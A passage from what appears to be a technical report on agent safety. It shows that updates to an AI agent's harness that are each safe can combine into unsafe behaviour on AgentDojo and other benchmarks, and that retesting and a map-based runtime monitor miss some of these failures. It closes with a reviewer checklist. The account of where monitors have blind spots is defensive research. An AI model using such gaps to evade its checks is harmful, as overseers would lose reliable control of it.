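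The experiments used the model Qwen3-32B and updates that were not designed to cause harm. For every pair of updates to different components, the researchers ran the original harness, the harness with each update alone, and the harness with both. They kept a pair only if the original and both single-update versions were safe and the agent remained useful under each update alone. They counted a failure only if they could also trace the violation to the combination in the record of the run. For triples, they ran all eight versions and required the seven with fewer than three updates to be safe.

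| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples with every pair safe |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.01%) | 15 of 138 (10.87%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.18%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.53%) | 3 of 578 (0.52%) |

These failures occur because the parts don't logically imply the whole. Two updates that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, even when the tests of both single updates are correct. The triples show that checking every pair isn't enough either, just as pair requirements can't exactly enforce "at most two switches are on". The failure rates vary too much between benchmarks to predict how often other harnesses will fail, and 11 pairs is a small sample.

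Testing the complete harness after each update helps but can still miss failures, because a test reveals an interaction only if the run activates it. Evidence from the tests may therefore not hold in later use. A method that retested the whole harness missed 6 of the 22 unsafe AgentDojo pairs.

Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Ten stored items in each of three components give 1,300 combinations of items from different components, and one new item adds another 120. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of likely interactions and check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. On AgentDojo, this left 2 unsafe pairs and added 32.5 seconds per task, while checking every action left 1 and added 103.9 seconds. The map-based monitor can only catch interactions on its map, and a language model helps decide which ones to include.

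### What a reviewer should ask for

The early checks in this list need little more than paper, and failing one of them can make later measurements irrelevant.

1. Ask for the team requirement as a condition on the joint behaviour. If a team can raise its score by stopping other users' jobs, the requirement should make clear whether that counts as a failure.
2. Ask for a proof that the group requirements imply the team requirement, including every fact about the environment that it uses. Then look for a joint run that meets all the parts and violates the whole.
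3. Ask how many agents or components must be considered together, and check that every relevant set of that size lies inside some group.
4. Ask how the groups can meet all their requirements at once, using only what each agent knows when it has to act. One successful joint run rules out a contradiction, but it doesn't show that the agents can succeed whenever conditions change.
5. Ask which groups can affect one another and what each assumes about the rest. If the assumptions form a cycle, the argument must explain why the groups can't all break their promises together.
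6. Ask where each probability comes from. It should come from runs of the full team under operating conditions, or from a worst-case analysis that covers those conditions.
7. Add up the failure probabilities. Accept a better figure only with evidence about how the failures coincide, and don't count copies of one model as independent checks.
8. If the evidence comes from a smaller team, ask for the cutoff theorem and compare its conditions with the actual agents. Without such a theorem, the results apply only to the sizes tested.
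9. Ask for tests of the assembled team at its intended size, and for new tests whenever somebody changes an agent, a prompt, a tool or the membership of a group.
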